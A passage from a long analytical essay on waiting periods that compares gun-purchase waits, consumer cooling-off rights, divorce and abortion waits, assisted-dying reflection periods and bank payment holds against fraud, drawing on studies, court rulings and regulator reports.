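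Wisconsin suits such a comparison fairly well. It repealed its 48-hour wait for handguns in June 2015, long after the FBI's instant check had come into use, so the effect of the repeal isn't mixed with that of a new background check. Researchers compared the state with a "synthetic" Wisconsin, a weighted mix of states that kept their waits and whose earlier suicide rates together resembled Wisconsin's. They estimated that gun suicides rose by 6.5% after the repeal, relative to this mix. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* uses the same repeal to test a newer version of the method, with monthly data from 2002 and eight comparison states. But this is only one state, and the effects of anything else that happened only in Wisconsin after mid-2015 would be counted as effects of the repeal.

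The estimates have remained unstable even as methods have improved. In an earlier draft of the study with Saffouri, Compta and Hadah (2025) estimated a fall of 0.5 gun suicides per 100,000 people, which was not statistically significant. In the new version, a year later, the estimate was 0.92. The new version also reports a 37% fall among white people, who account for most gun suicides in the United States. This is hard to reconcile with an overall fall of 12% unless at least one of the figures is very imprecise. The study's rough estimate that waiting periods prevent about 3,000 deaths a year also calls for caution, because a fall of 0.92 per 100,000 comes to 3,000 only in a population about the size of the whole country, and most states have no waiting period.

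People can also get around a waiting period by choosing another method or going to a state without one. The evidence on switching methods is mostly reassuring, except in the models with state trends. Distance seems to matter, since Arnold and Priestley found the largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period. An isolated state law may therefore achieve less than a regional one.

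RAND's final review, published in January 2026, covers 207 studies of gun laws. RAND disregards studies that only compare states at one point in time (The Trace, 2020). *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that RAND finds "moderate" evidence, one step below its top grade, that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides, but only "limited" evidence that they reduce total suicides and gun homicides. The stronger evidence for total homicides is odd, because a gun law should lower that total by reducing gun homicides. But RAND's grades depend on which studies measured which outcome. Its review also stops at the end of 2024, before the two latest suicide studies appeared.

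The evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides seems stronger than the evidence that they reduce homicides. Several teams using different methods found that gun suicides fell, often by around 5% to 7%, and the mechanism is easy to understand. The effect on homicide could be large, but estimates of it depend much more on how researchers classify the states and build the model.

### The rights objection

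Paul Ortega and Rebecca Scott say that they quickly passed background checks in New Mexico but still had to wait for their guns. They sued the state with the support of the National Rifle Association (NRA) on 15 May 2024, the day the seven-day law took effect. KANW's *Federal judge rules against New Mexico’s 7-day waiting period for gun purchases* (2026) quotes John Commerford of the NRA as saying, "A right delayed is a right denied." On this view, the number of lives saved cannot determine whether the law is justified, because the state is restricting a constitutional right for many people who have done nothing wrong in order to stop a few.

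The delay could also endanger someone who needs a gun for protection, such as a woman whose former partner has threatened to kill her. When gun-rights groups challenged Maine's law, the Maine Coalition to End Domestic Violence replied that a gun was more likely to be used against such a victim than to protect her, and that the coalition could help keep her safe during the wait. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Second Amendment Roundup* (2026), a legal commentary critical of the law, says this is little comfort to people facing death threats.

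Giffords, a group that supports waiting periods, cites an analysis of nearly a million first-time gun buyers in California that found no homicides among them or the people they lived with during the state's 10-day wait. This suggests that such deaths are rare. But at a homicide rate of 5 per 100,000 a year, only one or two people in a million would die in any ten days, so the analysis could easily miss a small group in serious danger. It also leaves out people who were injured in attacks but survived.

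Another objection is that lawmakers sometimes adopt waits after crimes that a wait would not have prevented. Maine passed its law after a man killed 18 people in Lewiston in October 2023. He had bought the gun more than three months earlier and already owned others. This is a fair criticism of using the shooting to justify the law, but it does not weaken the evidence on suicide.

### What the courts have decided

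Evidence about whether waiting periods save lives has a limited role in American courts, because the Supreme Court told judges in *Bruen* (2022) not to weigh a gun law's benefits against its burdens. Judges must first decide whether the Second Amendment's text, which protects a right "to keep and bear Arms", covers what the law restricts. If it does, the government must show that the law fits the country's historical tradition of regulating guns. Much of the legal dispute over waiting periods is therefore about whether a right to keep and carry a gun includes a right to acquire one.

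On 19 August 2025, the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, which includes New Mexico and Colorado, reversed a lower judge's refusal to block New Mexico's waiting period law. Judge Timothy Tymkovich wrote that cooling-off periods do not fit any historically grounded exception and that the law was "likely an unconstitutional burden" (quoted in Huffman, 2026, *Waiting Periods Ruled Unconstitutional*). The ruling was preliminary and came before a full decision on the case.

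The First Circuit, which includes Maine, took the opposite view on 3 April 2026 in *Beckwith v. Frey*. It held that the Amendment's text covers having and carrying guns, while a waiting period applies at an earlier stage. The challengers therefore had to show that the 72-hour wait was abusive, as a very long delay in issuing a permit might be. The court lifted the order that had blocked the law. The Volokh Conspiracy objects that by this logic the text would permit even a complete ban on transferring guns. The court's exception for abusive laws would presumably rule out such a ban, but it leaves open how long a wait must be to count as abusive.

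In October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the challenge to Maine's law, according to WGAN's *U.S. Supreme Court Declines to Hear Appeal of Maine 72-Hour Waiting Period* (2026). Declining a case does not mean that the Court agrees with the lower court's decision, so the conflict between the two appeals courts remains.

Challengers to New Mexico's seven-day waiting period have won further court orders since the Tenth Circuit's ruling. On 27 August 2026, Judge James Browning ordered the state not to apply the wait to Ortega and Scott, in a three-page judgment that gave no reasons. The governor's office said that the law still applied to everyone else. On 20 October, the Second Amendment Foundation and its partners announced that they had brought a new challenge, in JPFO's *SAF, PARTNERS CHALLENGE NEW MEXICO’S FIREARMS PURCHASE WAITING PERIOD* (2026). The gun-rights commentator Cam Edwards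 (2026) reported in *New Mexico AG Agrees to Broad Injunction Against Gun Waiting Period* that the state's attorney general agreed in November to halt enforcement more broadly. He then reported in *New Mexico's Gun Waiting Period Gets Shut Down in Federal Court* that a federal court had blocked the wait by 24 November. NRA-ILA, the NRA's lobbying arm, describes the agreed order as a preliminary injunction, which would not be a final ruling on the law.

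Colorado has a three-day waiting period, which it was still defending in court in August 2026 (Knighton, 2026, *Colorado Makes Arguments Defending Waiting Period in Court*). The Tenth Circuit's reasoning makes the law harder to defend, although a court could still treat a three-day wait differently from a seven-day one.

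## Waiting periods for purchases, divorce, abortion and assisted dying

Americans who buy from a door-to-door salesperson are bound by the contract as soon as they sign, but they have three business days to cancel it. Unlike some gun buyers, they don't have to wait before buying. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, adopted this rule in 1972. According to the FTC, it applies to sales of more than $25 in the buyer's home, and to sales in workplaces, dormitories and temporary premises such as hotel rooms.

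*Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) describes the sales methods that worried lawmakers at the time. Customers at home could not walk away from a salesperson, and many people felt it was rude to ask a visitor to leave. In one company's script, which Maryland's attorney general gave to Congress, the salesperson offered a camera package for $9.97 a year but ended by asking the customer to pay that amount every month. Supporters of the cooling-off rule expected buyers to reconsider once the salesperson had gone, and perhaps to find a better price elsewhere.

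### How rarely buyers cancel

In 2010, Sovern's assistants phoned 1,875 American businesses, most of them home improvement contractors. Of the 200 that answered questions, 155 said they gave customers written notice of a right to cancel. About 35% of these said customers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% of customers did. Only 3% of the businesses said that 10% or more did.

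Most of the businesses the assistants called did not take part, and those that did were describing their own customers. But two surveys for the FTC in 1981 gave similar results. In one, executives of direct-selling companies reported that customers cancelled 0.3% of contracts within three days. In the other, researchers questioned more than 1,400 consumers, and none of those who had recently bought from a direct seller had used the rule.

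Perhaps few buyers regretted their purchases. Only 28 people in the consumer survey were dissatisfied, and most of them took no action. Sellers may also have stopped using high-pressure tactics because reluctant customers could now cancel. Sovern doubts this, since dishonest sellers have little reason to fear a right that hardly anyone uses.

His survey suggests that some buyers don't know they can cancel or don't feel free to. Among sellers who gave only a written notice, 53% said nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right to cancel aloud. One seller avoided the subject because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation". The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as what they sold, but the gap would be hard to explain if every buyer who wanted to cancel did so.

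The three days may also end too early. In the consumer survey, 81.8% of buyers received their goods only after the period had ended, so they could not judge the product before deciding whether to cancel. The European Union's 14-day right to withdraw from online, telephone and doorstep purchases avoids this problem because the period for goods normally starts on delivery. Buyers don't have to give a reason, and if the trader fails to tell them about the right, they have up to 12 more months to use it. Since June 2026, online sellers have also had to provide a way to withdraw on their website.

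Starting the period on delivery also has drawbacks. The experiments on ownership described earlier suggest that goods are harder to give up once they are in the house. Other buyers may exploit the right by using something for a few days and then returning it. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria*, an Australian government review, lists this kind of moral hazard among the costs.

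A right to cancel helps only a buyer who acts in time, whereas a compulsory wait applies to everyone. In 1968 the United States House of Representatives voted to make lenders disclose their terms three days before completing a loan secured on the borrower's home. House and Senate negotiators replaced this wait with a right to cancel within three days after completion, and the official report on the negotiations gave no reason for the change. A borrower with doubts therefore had to send a notice to escape the debt, when under the House version she could have avoided it by doing nothing.

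The compulsory waiting period would also have delayed homeowners who needed the money immediately to fix a leaking roof. A right to cancel avoids that delay. More than four-fifths of the sellers who answered Sovern's question about cost said the right had cost them little or nothing.

### Divorce in China

Until 2021, Chinese couples who agreed on the terms could register a divorce in about half an hour, according to *Calling it quits*, a guide by the law firm Withers. They now have to wait 30 days after applying, which officials call a cooling-off period, and either spouse can withdraw the application during that time. If neither does, the couple have another 30 days to return together for the certificate. Otherwise the application lapses and they stay married.

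Couples hurried to divorce before China's cooling-off rule began, which made the later fall in divorces look larger. Chen and Wee (2021), in *China Tried to Slow Divorces by Making Couples Wait. Instead, They Rushed*, put filings in the last three months of 2020 at over a million, up 13% on a year earlier. Sixth Tone's *Cool-Off Period Greatly Lowers Divorce Rate, China Says* (2021) reported 296,000 divorces in the first quarter of 2021, down 72% from the previous quarter.

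An example with invented numbers shows how much of the fall could come from timing alone. Suppose couples normally file 100 applications a quarter, but 13 couples rush to apply before the new rule starts. Applications rise to 113 in the last quarter of 2020 and fall to 87 in the first quarter of 2021. The new rule delays each divorce by about a month, so only couples who apply in January or February, about two-thirds of the 87, can divorce by the end of March. Divorces therefore fall from 113 to 58, or by 49%, even though no couple has changed its mind.

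A count from Wuhan has a similar flaw. The city accepted applications from 3,096 couples in January 2021, and 1,309 of them had divorced by 5 March. China Services Info's *Cooling-off period cooling off divorce rates* concludes that the other 58% had given up. But by 5 March, only couples who had applied in the first few days of January had run out of time to collect their divorce certificate. A couple who applied on 31 January had until the end of March.

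The fall in divorces lasted longer than a pure delay would explain. China's Ministry of Civil Affairs counted about 3.7 million registered divorces in 2020 and 2.1 million in 2021, though the number had risen to about 2.6 million by 2023. Some of the later divorces may have been postponed from earlier years, and the pandemic disrupted all of these years. *The Impact of Divorce Cooling-Off Period on Registered Divorces* estimates that the rule reduced registered divorces by about 2.6 million a year. This seems too high, because it implies that without the rule China would have had 4.7 million in 2021, a million more than during the rush in 2020.

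The ministry's registration figures also leave out divorces granted by courts, so a couple who gave up on registration and sued for divorce would appear to have stayed together.

### Korean and Swedish evidence

South Korea offers a better test because its local courts voluntarily adopted waiting periods at different times from 2004, before a national law made them compulsory. The national wait is normally one month, or three for couples with children. Lee (2013), in *The Impact of a Mandatory Cooling-off Period on Divorce*, compared courts that adopted the policy earlier with those that adopted it later and found that it significantly reduced the divorce rate. Wie and Kim (2015), in *Between Calm and Passion*, found that more couples cancelled their applications and fewer completed a divorce, while the number of applications did not change.

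In Korea, couples applied for divorce as often as before and dropped out later. This fits a fading hot state better than present bias, because in the beta-delta model described earlier, a wait that starts with an application discourages present-biased people from applying at all.

Lee (2010), in *Projection Bias in Divorce*, treats such reversals as signs of projection bias, the tendency to assume that a present feeling will last. Some of the couples probably avoided a mistake. Others may have dropped the divorce because one spouse pressured the other or because they could not face going back to court. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to follow the couples for years to see whether they stayed together and were glad they had.

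*Divorce law reform, family stability, and children's long-term outcomes* (2024) found that families with greater exposure to Sweden's reconsideration period were 18.8% less likely to divorce, and their children were 1.8% more likely to finish upper secondary school. The educational gain is small, but it is a reason for a waiting period that does not depend on whether the parents would regret divorcing. The same reasoning could also justify keeping together some couples who would rather part, so the study describes a trade-off between the parents' freedom and their children's interests.

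### When one spouse can stop the process

China's rule is partly independent-party friction because it lets either spouse veto a registered divorce. If one cancels during the 30 days, the other has to start again and can do so only with the first one's cooperation (The Korea Times, 2022). An abusive husband can therefore agree to a divorce, withdraw a week later and repeat this as often as he likes.

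His wife can sue instead, but courts often refuse a first petition, so the person who most needs to leave may face the longest delay. South Korean courts can shorten or waive the wait in urgent cases such as domestic violence, which protects victims while keeping the delay for everyone else. This exception works only if the victim can tell the court about the abuse and the court believes her.

The wait also puts money at risk. In China Daily's *Couples seeking divorce given some breathing space* (2021), an expert named Chen said the law should specify who owes the debt if one spouse borrows a large sum during the 30 days. She also wanted the law to list conditions under which couples could separate immediately.

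Other people find the month useful even though they still divorce. Li, a woman from Chengdu who divorced after the wait, said it had given her the chance to make her final decision, according to the Hangzhou government's *Couples seeking divorce given some breathing space* (2021). A study that counted only reversals would not measure this benefit.

### Abortion: one trip or two

In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the United States Supreme Court upheld Pennsylvania's 24-hour wait for abortions, reasoning that it helped women make a well-considered decision and imposed only a small burden. *Cooling off or Burdened?* (Myers 2021) points out that the justices relied on intuition, because courts had struck down earlier waiting periods before anyone could study them for long.

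Only some of the waiting periods that states introduced after *Casey* require an extra trip, which helps to separate the effect of delay from the effect of added effort. By 2018, 15 states with waiting periods let a woman receive the compulsory information remotely, such as by phone, so she needed only one trip. Another 11 required her to receive it in person and then return for the abortion. Myers used a difference-in-differences design to estimate how each type of wait affected abortions and births.

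Waiting periods for abortion that required one trip had no substantial effect on abortions or births. Where women had to make two trips, the abortion rate among residents fell by 8.9%, second-trimester abortions rose by 19.1% and births rose by 1.5%. The changes in abortions and births are consistent with each other. About 18% of pregnant women in the United States sought an abortion in 2017, so the estimates imply about 1.6 fewer abortions and 1.2 more births per 100 pregnancies, leaving miscarriages aside.

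If women were reconsidering because they had more time, a waiting period that required only one trip should have had an effect too. The rise in births was largest in counties far from a provider and in those with high poverty or unemployment, and about 2.5 times as large among Black women as among white women. This pattern points to travel and money as the obstacle, and Myers interprets it the same way. It fits less well with the reply a supporter of the law could make, that a conversation in person is more persuasive than a phone call.

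In 2015, Tennessee began requiring women seeking an abortion to make two trips, with a 48-hour wait between them. Myers reports that the economists Lindo and Pineda-Torres found a 62% rise in the share of abortions in the second trimester. Their estimates also suggested that fewer women had abortions, but were too imprecise to rule out chance. Later abortions usually cost more and may require a different procedure, so a delay can harm women who had no doubts. The Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022 and Tennessee has since banned nearly all abortions, but waiting periods still matter in some states where abortion is legal.

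### How certain women were in Utah

In May 2012 Utah became the first state to enforce a 72-hour wait for abortions, which began after a required in-person visit. Roberts, Turok and Belusa (2016), in *Utah's 72-Hour Waiting Period for Abortion*, surveyed 500 women at this visit, before any counselling, and phoned them three weeks later. The women's answers to 16 questions about how sure they were gave a score from 0 (no conflict) to 100. The average was 15, and a score below 25 usually means someone will act on her decision. About 70% preferred an abortion and were not conflicted, 25% preferred one but had some doubts, and 5% preferred to have the baby.

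The researchers reached 309 of the women again. By then, 86% had had an abortion. A few had miscarried or learned they had never been pregnant, and seven were still trying to get an abortion. The remaining 27 were no longer seeking one, were undecided or had passed the clinic's time limit.

| What the 27 women had said before the wait | Number |
|---|---|
| Preferred to have the baby | 11 |
| Preferred an abortion but felt conflicted | 9 |
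| Preferred an abortion and did not feel conflicted | 7 |

Most of those who did not go ahead had therefore been unsure from the start. The wait may have helped some of them. Among the 34 women who were still pregnant, four said that other people had supported them, including one whose boyfriend had changed his behaviour. In such cases, the women learned something new during the wait. But six gave financial reasons, and one missed the clinic's time limit because of the wait.

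Not all 27 changed course because of the law, either. In earlier studies of clinics with little or no required wait, 2% to 7% of women did not have the abortion they had come for. Clinics also commonly encourage women with doubts to take more time. Roberts and colleagues conclude that Utah's rule is an unnecessary burden because it imposes the same delay on the 70% who are sure. They did not ask the women months or years later whether they were glad about the outcome, so the study cannot show how many avoided an abortion they would have regretted.

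Women who had an abortion waited eight days on average, longer than the required 72 hours, mostly because appointments were lacking or they had to arrange travel and work. The extra visit cost an average of $44, about 11% of what they paid for the abortion. To arrange the visit, 6% had to tell someone, such as an employer or a relative, that they were seeking an abortion. This could be dangerous for some women, as 9% of the sample reported violence from the man involved in the pregnancy. When the researchers asked about the hardest part of waiting, 22% said they wanted it to be over, and 8% said it made them question their decision.

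State representative Steve Eliason, who sponsored the law, did not think the findings counted against it. "Even if it's effective for a handful of people, what's the rush?" he asked, according to KQED's *Study*. Someone who believes that abortion ends a life might think a few changed minds outweigh a great deal of inconvenience. Those who regard the decision as the woman's own would ask whether those few women were better off, and whether helping them required delaying everyone.

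A survey of people who have already begun a procedure tends to understate how many it keeps out. In Utah, Roberts and colleagues could study only women who came to the first visit, so their sample left out anyone who stayed at home because she could not manage two trips. It also left out the women whom the researchers failed to reach three weeks later. These gaps may help explain why the Utah results seem hard to reconcile with the 8.9% fall in abortions that Myers found.

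### Assisted dying

Canada's first law on medical assistance in dying, passed in 2016, required ten days between a patient's signed request and the procedure. Doctors or nurse practitioners could shorten the wait if the patient was about to die or lose the ability to make her own medical decisions. She also had to confirm her consent immediately before the procedure.

In 2021 Canada's Parliament abolished the ten-day wait for assisted dying for people whose natural death is reasonably foreseeable. Practitioners had told the government that most patients had thought about the decision for a long time before signing their request, and that the wait prolonged their suffering. The same law requires at least 90 days for assessing requests from people whose natural death is not reasonably foreseeable, unless they are about to lose capacity.

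Audrey Parker, a woman in Halifax with terminal cancer, died with medical assistance in November 2018, earlier than she wanted, because she had to confirm her consent at the end and feared she would lose the capacity to do so if she waited. The experiments on waiting suggest that having to confirm after a delay makes people reconsider, but the requirement also excludes people whose illness leaves them unable to answer. Since 2021, approved patients in Parker's position have been able to waive the final confirmation in advance.

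Several American states have shortened their waits too. Oregon kept its 15-day wait between two spoken requests, but since 2020 doctors have been able to waive it for patients likely to die before it ends. In the exemption's first year, doctors used it for about a fifth of the people who received prescriptions.

| Place | Earlier wait | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, death foreseeable | 10 days | None (2021) |
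| Oregon | 15 days | 15 days, waived if the patient is likely to die sooner (2020) |
| California | 15 days | 48 hours (2022) |
| Washington | 15 days | 7 days (2023) |
| Hawaii | 20 days | 5 days (2023) |
| Colorado | 15 days | 7 days (2024) |

The bill for England and Wales that the House of Commons passed in June 2025 was more cautious. It required two reflection periods, of 7 and then 14 days, with the second cut to 48 hours for patients likely to die within a month.

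Many patients die before they can have an assisted death, but the legal wait seems to explain only part of this. In Health Canada's annual figures, about 15% of the people who made a written request in 2019, when the ten-day wait still applied, died of other causes first. In 2024, after Parliament had abolished the wait for most patients, the share was about 18%. People often ask late, assessments take time and some patients choose a later date. The share who withdrew their request was about 4% in 2019 and 3% in 2024. If the wait had led many patients to change their minds, withdrawals should have fallen more sharply, although the people making requests may have changed in other ways.

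The best argument for a waiting period before an assisted death is that the wish to live can change quickly. In a 1999 study by Harvey Chochinov and colleagues, 168 cancer patients near the end of life rated their will to live twice a day. On average, a patient's largest change within 12 hours was about a third of the scale. These patients had not asked for an assisted death, and those who do may be more settled. But a person who dies during a temporary low cannot regret it afterwards, so surveys of regret cannot detect the mistake.

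Oregon's law lets patients change their minds even after the wait, because they must take the drug themselves. About a third of those who receive a prescription never take it. Some die first, while others may find it enough to know that they have the choice. A Canadian patient whose clinician gives the injection can also refuse at the last moment, but someone must schedule the injection, which may make it harder to put off.

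## Payment delays against fraud

A payment hold gives customers time to reconsider, as a waiting period for divorce or assisted dying does, but it must also protect them from someone who is trying to stop them from reconsidering. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a fraudster tricks the victim into sending the money. British consumers lost £460 million to APP fraud in 2023, according to *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study by the consultancy Frontier Economics for Britain's Payment Systems Regulator.

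### How the money disappears

The fraudster first gives the victim a reason to pay. He may pose as her bank, sell her goods that don't exist, or spend months building a romance or promoting an investment. He then sends her the details of a "mule" account, whose holder receives and passes on stolen money for criminals. She logs in and approves the payment herself, so a password check does not stop it, and her bank may see nothing odd. Britain's Faster Payments system delivers the money almost immediately, so the mule can send it on to a second mule before the victim complains.

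Someone who has paid for non-existent goods finds out when the goods fail to arrive, but victims of investment scams may take as long as 18 months on average to report them, according to Refundee, a company that helps victims claim their money back. By then there is usually little left to recover. In the first year of Britain's current reimbursement rules, the firms that received stolen money returned 16% of the value of claims, and nothing in nearly three-quarters of cases.

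Stopping a payment is therefore much better than trying to recover it. But a wait alone may not be enough, as June's case in Singapore suggested, because a victim who can believe in an investment for 18 months can also believe in it throughout a four-day hold.

### Britain's power to hold suspicious payments

Since 30 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had more time to hold outgoing payments while they investigate possible fraud. They can hold a payment until the end of the fourth business day after they receive the customer's order. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains how the regulator expects firms to use the extra time.

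The Reserve Bank of India's discussion paper *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) describes the British limit as 72 hours. That figure counts only the extension. British firms already had until the end of the next business day to complete a payment, and the new law added three business days, which is 72 hours without weekends. If a customer orders a payment on a Thursday, her bank has until the end of Friday to establish grounds for suspicion. If it does, it can hold the payment until the end of the following Wednesday.

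The bank must have "reasonable grounds to suspect" that the payment results from fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer. The Financial Conduct Authority interprets this as more than speculation but less than knowledge. An unusual payment is a reason to ask questions, but it isn't necessarily suspicious, because even people with regular habits sometimes make one.

An example with invented numbers shows why the questions matter. Suppose that 200 of every million payments are attempted scams, and that a bank's software flags half of these along with 0.1% of honest payments. It flags 100 scams and about 1,000 honest payments, so only one alert in 11 is correct. If the bank then asks questions and clears 900 of the honest payments but none of the scams, half of the remaining 200 flagged payments are fraudulent. The bank has a much better case for holding those 200 than for holding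 everything the software flagged.

The bank may use the hold only to find out whether it should make the payment, for example by contacting the customer, the police or the recipient's bank. Once it decides that it should, it must pay immediately. The British hold therefore works mainly by having an independent party check the payment, and four days is the longest the bank can take.

By the end of the next business day, the bank must tell the customer about the delay, the reason for it and anything it needs from her, unless it suspects her of involvement in the fraud or the law forbids telling her. It must also cover any interest or charges that the delay causes, such as a late fee on her credit card, even if it never makes the payment. It doesn't have to compensate her for other losses, such as an investment she missed.

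The regulator's draft guidance included a list of warning signs. Many firms objected that the list would not keep up with new kinds of fraud and would encourage them to delay any payment that matched it. Others wanted to keep it because they feared banks would delay too many legitimate payments without it. The regulator removed the list and left more to firms' judgement, which lets them respond to new scams but makes it harder for customers to predict which payments will be delayed.

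A bank may still suspect fraud after four days without being able to confirm it. It must then decide whether to refuse the payment under the existing conditions, which the new law doesn't change. Firms also asked whether they could use the hold to persuade a customer not to pay, because a victim whose bank simply refuses may send the money through another bank. The regulator confirmed that the law does not prevent firms from doing so.

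### Why fraud fell after October 2024

On 7 October 2024, about three weeks before the new power began, British payment firms had to start reimbursing eligible victims of APP fraud up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. A firm can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a clear warning, unless a vulnerability made it harder for her to protect herself. Firms therefore had a stronger financial reason to stop suspicious payments at about the time the law allowed them longer to investigate.

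Frontier Economics estimated that fraud through Faster Payments was £6.1 million a month lower in the year from October 2024 than in April to December 2023. This is a fall of 21%, or £73 million a year. The consultancy left out the first nine months of 2024 because firms were already preparing for the duty. It also adjusted for a summer peak in fraud, because summer made up a larger part of the 2023 period. Without this adjustment, the estimated fall would have been £1.6 million a month larger.

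Figures from UK Finance, the industry's trade association, seem to show the opposite. Claims for this type of fraud rose by 20% in 2025, from £384 million to £461 million. UK Finance counts a claim when the firm closes it, so the 2025 total includes investment scams from before October 2024. Frontier Economics instead dated each scam by when the victim paid, and included only those that victims reported within six months.

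Late claims for investment scams are probably only part of the explanation. Without investment scams, UK Finance's figures were still 21% higher in the second half of 2025 than two years earlier. Some of this increase may be real, since the number of scam payments began to climb in April 2025 and by June had passed its 2023 peak, mostly because of low-value scams. The six-month cut-off could also exaggerate the fall if other scams now take longer to come to light.

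Some of the evidence that the reimbursement duty reduced fraud comes from differences between firms. At the five firms whose customers had lost the largest share of their payments to fraud, that share fell by between 43% and 88%. Frontier Economics attributes this pattern partly to the duty, because firms with more fraud had more to gain from reducing it. But a firm with an unusually bad 2023 would probably have improved even without the duty.

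Firms seem to have become more willing to delay payments once they had to reimburse customers for fraud. Of the 12 firms from outside the earlier voluntary reimbursement scheme that described their measures in detail, six had introduced or changed payment delays, compared with two of the 11 firms that were already reimbursing customers. These counts depend on the consultancy's own judgement in classifying the firms' descriptions. One firm from outside the scheme expected to lose £15 million to £20 million a year under the new duty. Its chief executive led a project that introduced new detection models and a system for holding and releasing payments, and its actual losses were about half the forecast.

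None of this shows how much fraud the delays themselves prevented. The duty and the delay power began in the same month for the whole industry, while firms were also adding staff, warnings and better software. Frontier Economics treated the delay power as background to its evaluation and did not estimate the power's effect.

One bank reported that scams in which fraudsters impersonate it fell by more than 70% after it introduced two measures that didn't rely on delaying payments. It added an indicator to its app that shows customers whether the bank is really calling them, and it adopted new rules for detecting the impersonators. If the indicator accounts for much of the fall, giving customers timely information can prevent some of the fraud that payment holds are meant to stop.

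### Missing figures on holds

The Financial Conduct Authority expects firms to record why they delayed each payment, for how long and whether they eventually made it. The regulator planned to collect this data and then consult on permanent monitoring. But when Frontier Economics did its evaluation, firms provided no comparable figures on how often they held payments or how many of those payments were genuine. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the holds save enough money to justify the inconvenience.

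In 2025, one firm increased the number of alerts its fraud investigators received each week by 207%, and it reported that the value of the fraud it prevented rose by 193%. If the alerts caused all of that rise, the extra alerts were almost as productive as the earlier ones, and the firm could have added more before they became much less useful. The figures do not show how many honest customers it delayed.

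There is also no figure for how many victims insist on paying after a warning. Firms told Frontier Economics that changing a victim's mind can take several calls, some lasting hours, and that some people never accept that they are being deceived. Persuading victims is especially difficult in romance and investment scams, where the fraudster has had time to earn their trust. A hold also cannot stop scams the bank fails to notice. In 2025, one large bank that had invested heavily in detection identified 53% of scams by value before the payment was complete.

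Firms say they aim their checks at risky payments and customers, so the burden falls unevenly. One firm said it focuses on elderly people with large balances and little technical experience. Another worried about businesses, since a held payment can leave employees without their wages or disrupt a property purchase. The financial ombudsman reported relatively few complaints about delays. This is mildly reassuring, though many people will put up with a delay without complaining formally.

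Checks that require more effort can also lead customers to abandon payments. One bank began asking customers to use a card reader the first time they paid a merchant through another company's app. The share of such payments that customers completed then fell by about 10 percentage points, according to a company in that market, which had an interest in fewer checks. A few of the abandoned payments may have been scams, but most were presumably legitimate because they were to merchants.

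### Fixed triggers in Singapore and India

A rule with a fixed trigger can delay a scam payment that the bank has failed to recognise. Singapore's 24-hour hold depends on how much of the balance leaves the account, while the Reserve Bank of India proposed in April 2026 a delay based on the size of each transfer.

| | Britain | Singapore | India's April 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the delay | The bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud | More than half of a balance of at least S$50,000 leaves within 24 hours | A transfer exceeds ₹10,000 |
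| Longest delay | End of the fourth business day after the order | 24 hours | One hour |
| How a customer can avoid or shorten it | Satisfy the bank that the payment is genuine | Complete an extra check, such as at a cash machine | Approve the payment or the recipient in advance |

Indians reported 2.8 million digital payment frauds worth about ₹229 billion in 2025, up from 260,000 worth ₹5.5 billion in 2021. Payments above ₹10,000 account for 45% of reported cases but 98.5% of the money lost. A delay on payments above that amount would therefore apply to nearly all the money lost without slowing smaller transfers.

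Under the proposal, the bank would hold the money for an hour, during which the customer could cancel for any reason. If the payment looked unusual, the bank would explain its concerns and ask her to confirm it. Payments to merchants, recurring payments and cheques would be exempt. The central bank notes that merchants have already been checked and that customers can usually dispute such payments, whereas transfers between bank accounts have no comparable protection.

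The Reserve Bank of India expects the one-hour delay to break the fraudster's psychological hold on the victim. It may if she hangs up and calls her bank or a relative, but a fraudster can easily keep her on the phone for an hour. The delay is also little help to someone buying non-existent goods, because she doesn't expect them to arrive that soon.

Fraudsters can also adapt to a known threshold. The Indian proposal applies to each transaction separately, so a victim could send six payments of ₹9,000, or ₹54,000, without a wait. After British firms tightened controls on large payments, some reported that fraudsters were telling victims to split the money into smaller ones. The average number of payments per claim rose to 2 in July 2025, compared with a long-run average of 1.7.

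Singapore's rule is harder to avoid this way because it adds up withdrawals over 24 hours, but a patient fraudster could still have a victim send 45% of her balance one day and more the next. Britain's test has no published threshold to stay below, though a fraudster can still try to make a payment look ordinary.

Advance approval is another weakness in the Indian proposal. It would let someone pay a hospital deposit immediately, but the Reserve Bank of India acknowledges that fraudsters may persuade victims to use it. Singapore's banks rejected a similar exemption for this reason. Requiring a day's wait before an approval takes effect would make it harder for fraudsters to coach victims through it, but would also make the exemption useless in an emergency.

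The April paper was a request for comments and did not change any rules. In November 2026, Hindi and Punjabi newspapers reported a draft whose terms may differ from those of the earlier proposal.

### A trusted person's approval

The Reserve Bank of India also proposed requiring people aged 70 and over and people with disabilities to name a trusted person who would approve any transfer above ₹50,000. Transfers above that amount account for nearly 92% of the money lost to reported frauds. Other customers could choose the same protection, and payments to merchants would again be exempt.

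A daughter who hasn't spoken to the fraudster is much less likely to be frightened by his story, so requiring her approval may protect a victim who would wait out a one-hour delay. To stop a fraudster from getting the victim to replace her, changing the trusted person would take 24 hours. Leaving the scheme would also take 24 hours, and the bank would first have to explain the risks. A fraudster who kept up his story for a day could get past both safeguards.

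The trusted person would have no legal right to the money but could in effect block a payment. If she was travelling or asleep, even an urgent transfer would have to wait. A relative could also use the power to control someone financially, a danger the discussion paper does not list among the proposal's drawbacks. This danger is greatest for people who depend on the same relative for care, and many of them belong to the groups for whom the scheme would be compulsory. A compulsory scheme would also treat every 70-year-old as vulnerable, however capable she is of managing her own money.

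Under Ireland's milder arrangement, customers can name a trusted contact, whom the bank calls if it cannot reach them or suspects financial abuse. The contact has no power over payments, which protects the customer's independence better but still lets a victim pay if they are determined to.

India's central bank also suggested a check on accounts that receive stolen money. Banks would have to do an extra review before an account could receive more than a set amount in a year, possibly ₹2.5 million. This would mainly burden money mules and people whose accounts handle large sums, and it would not depend on persuading the victim. But criminals could respond by spreading the money over more accounts.

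### Fraud that moves elsewhere

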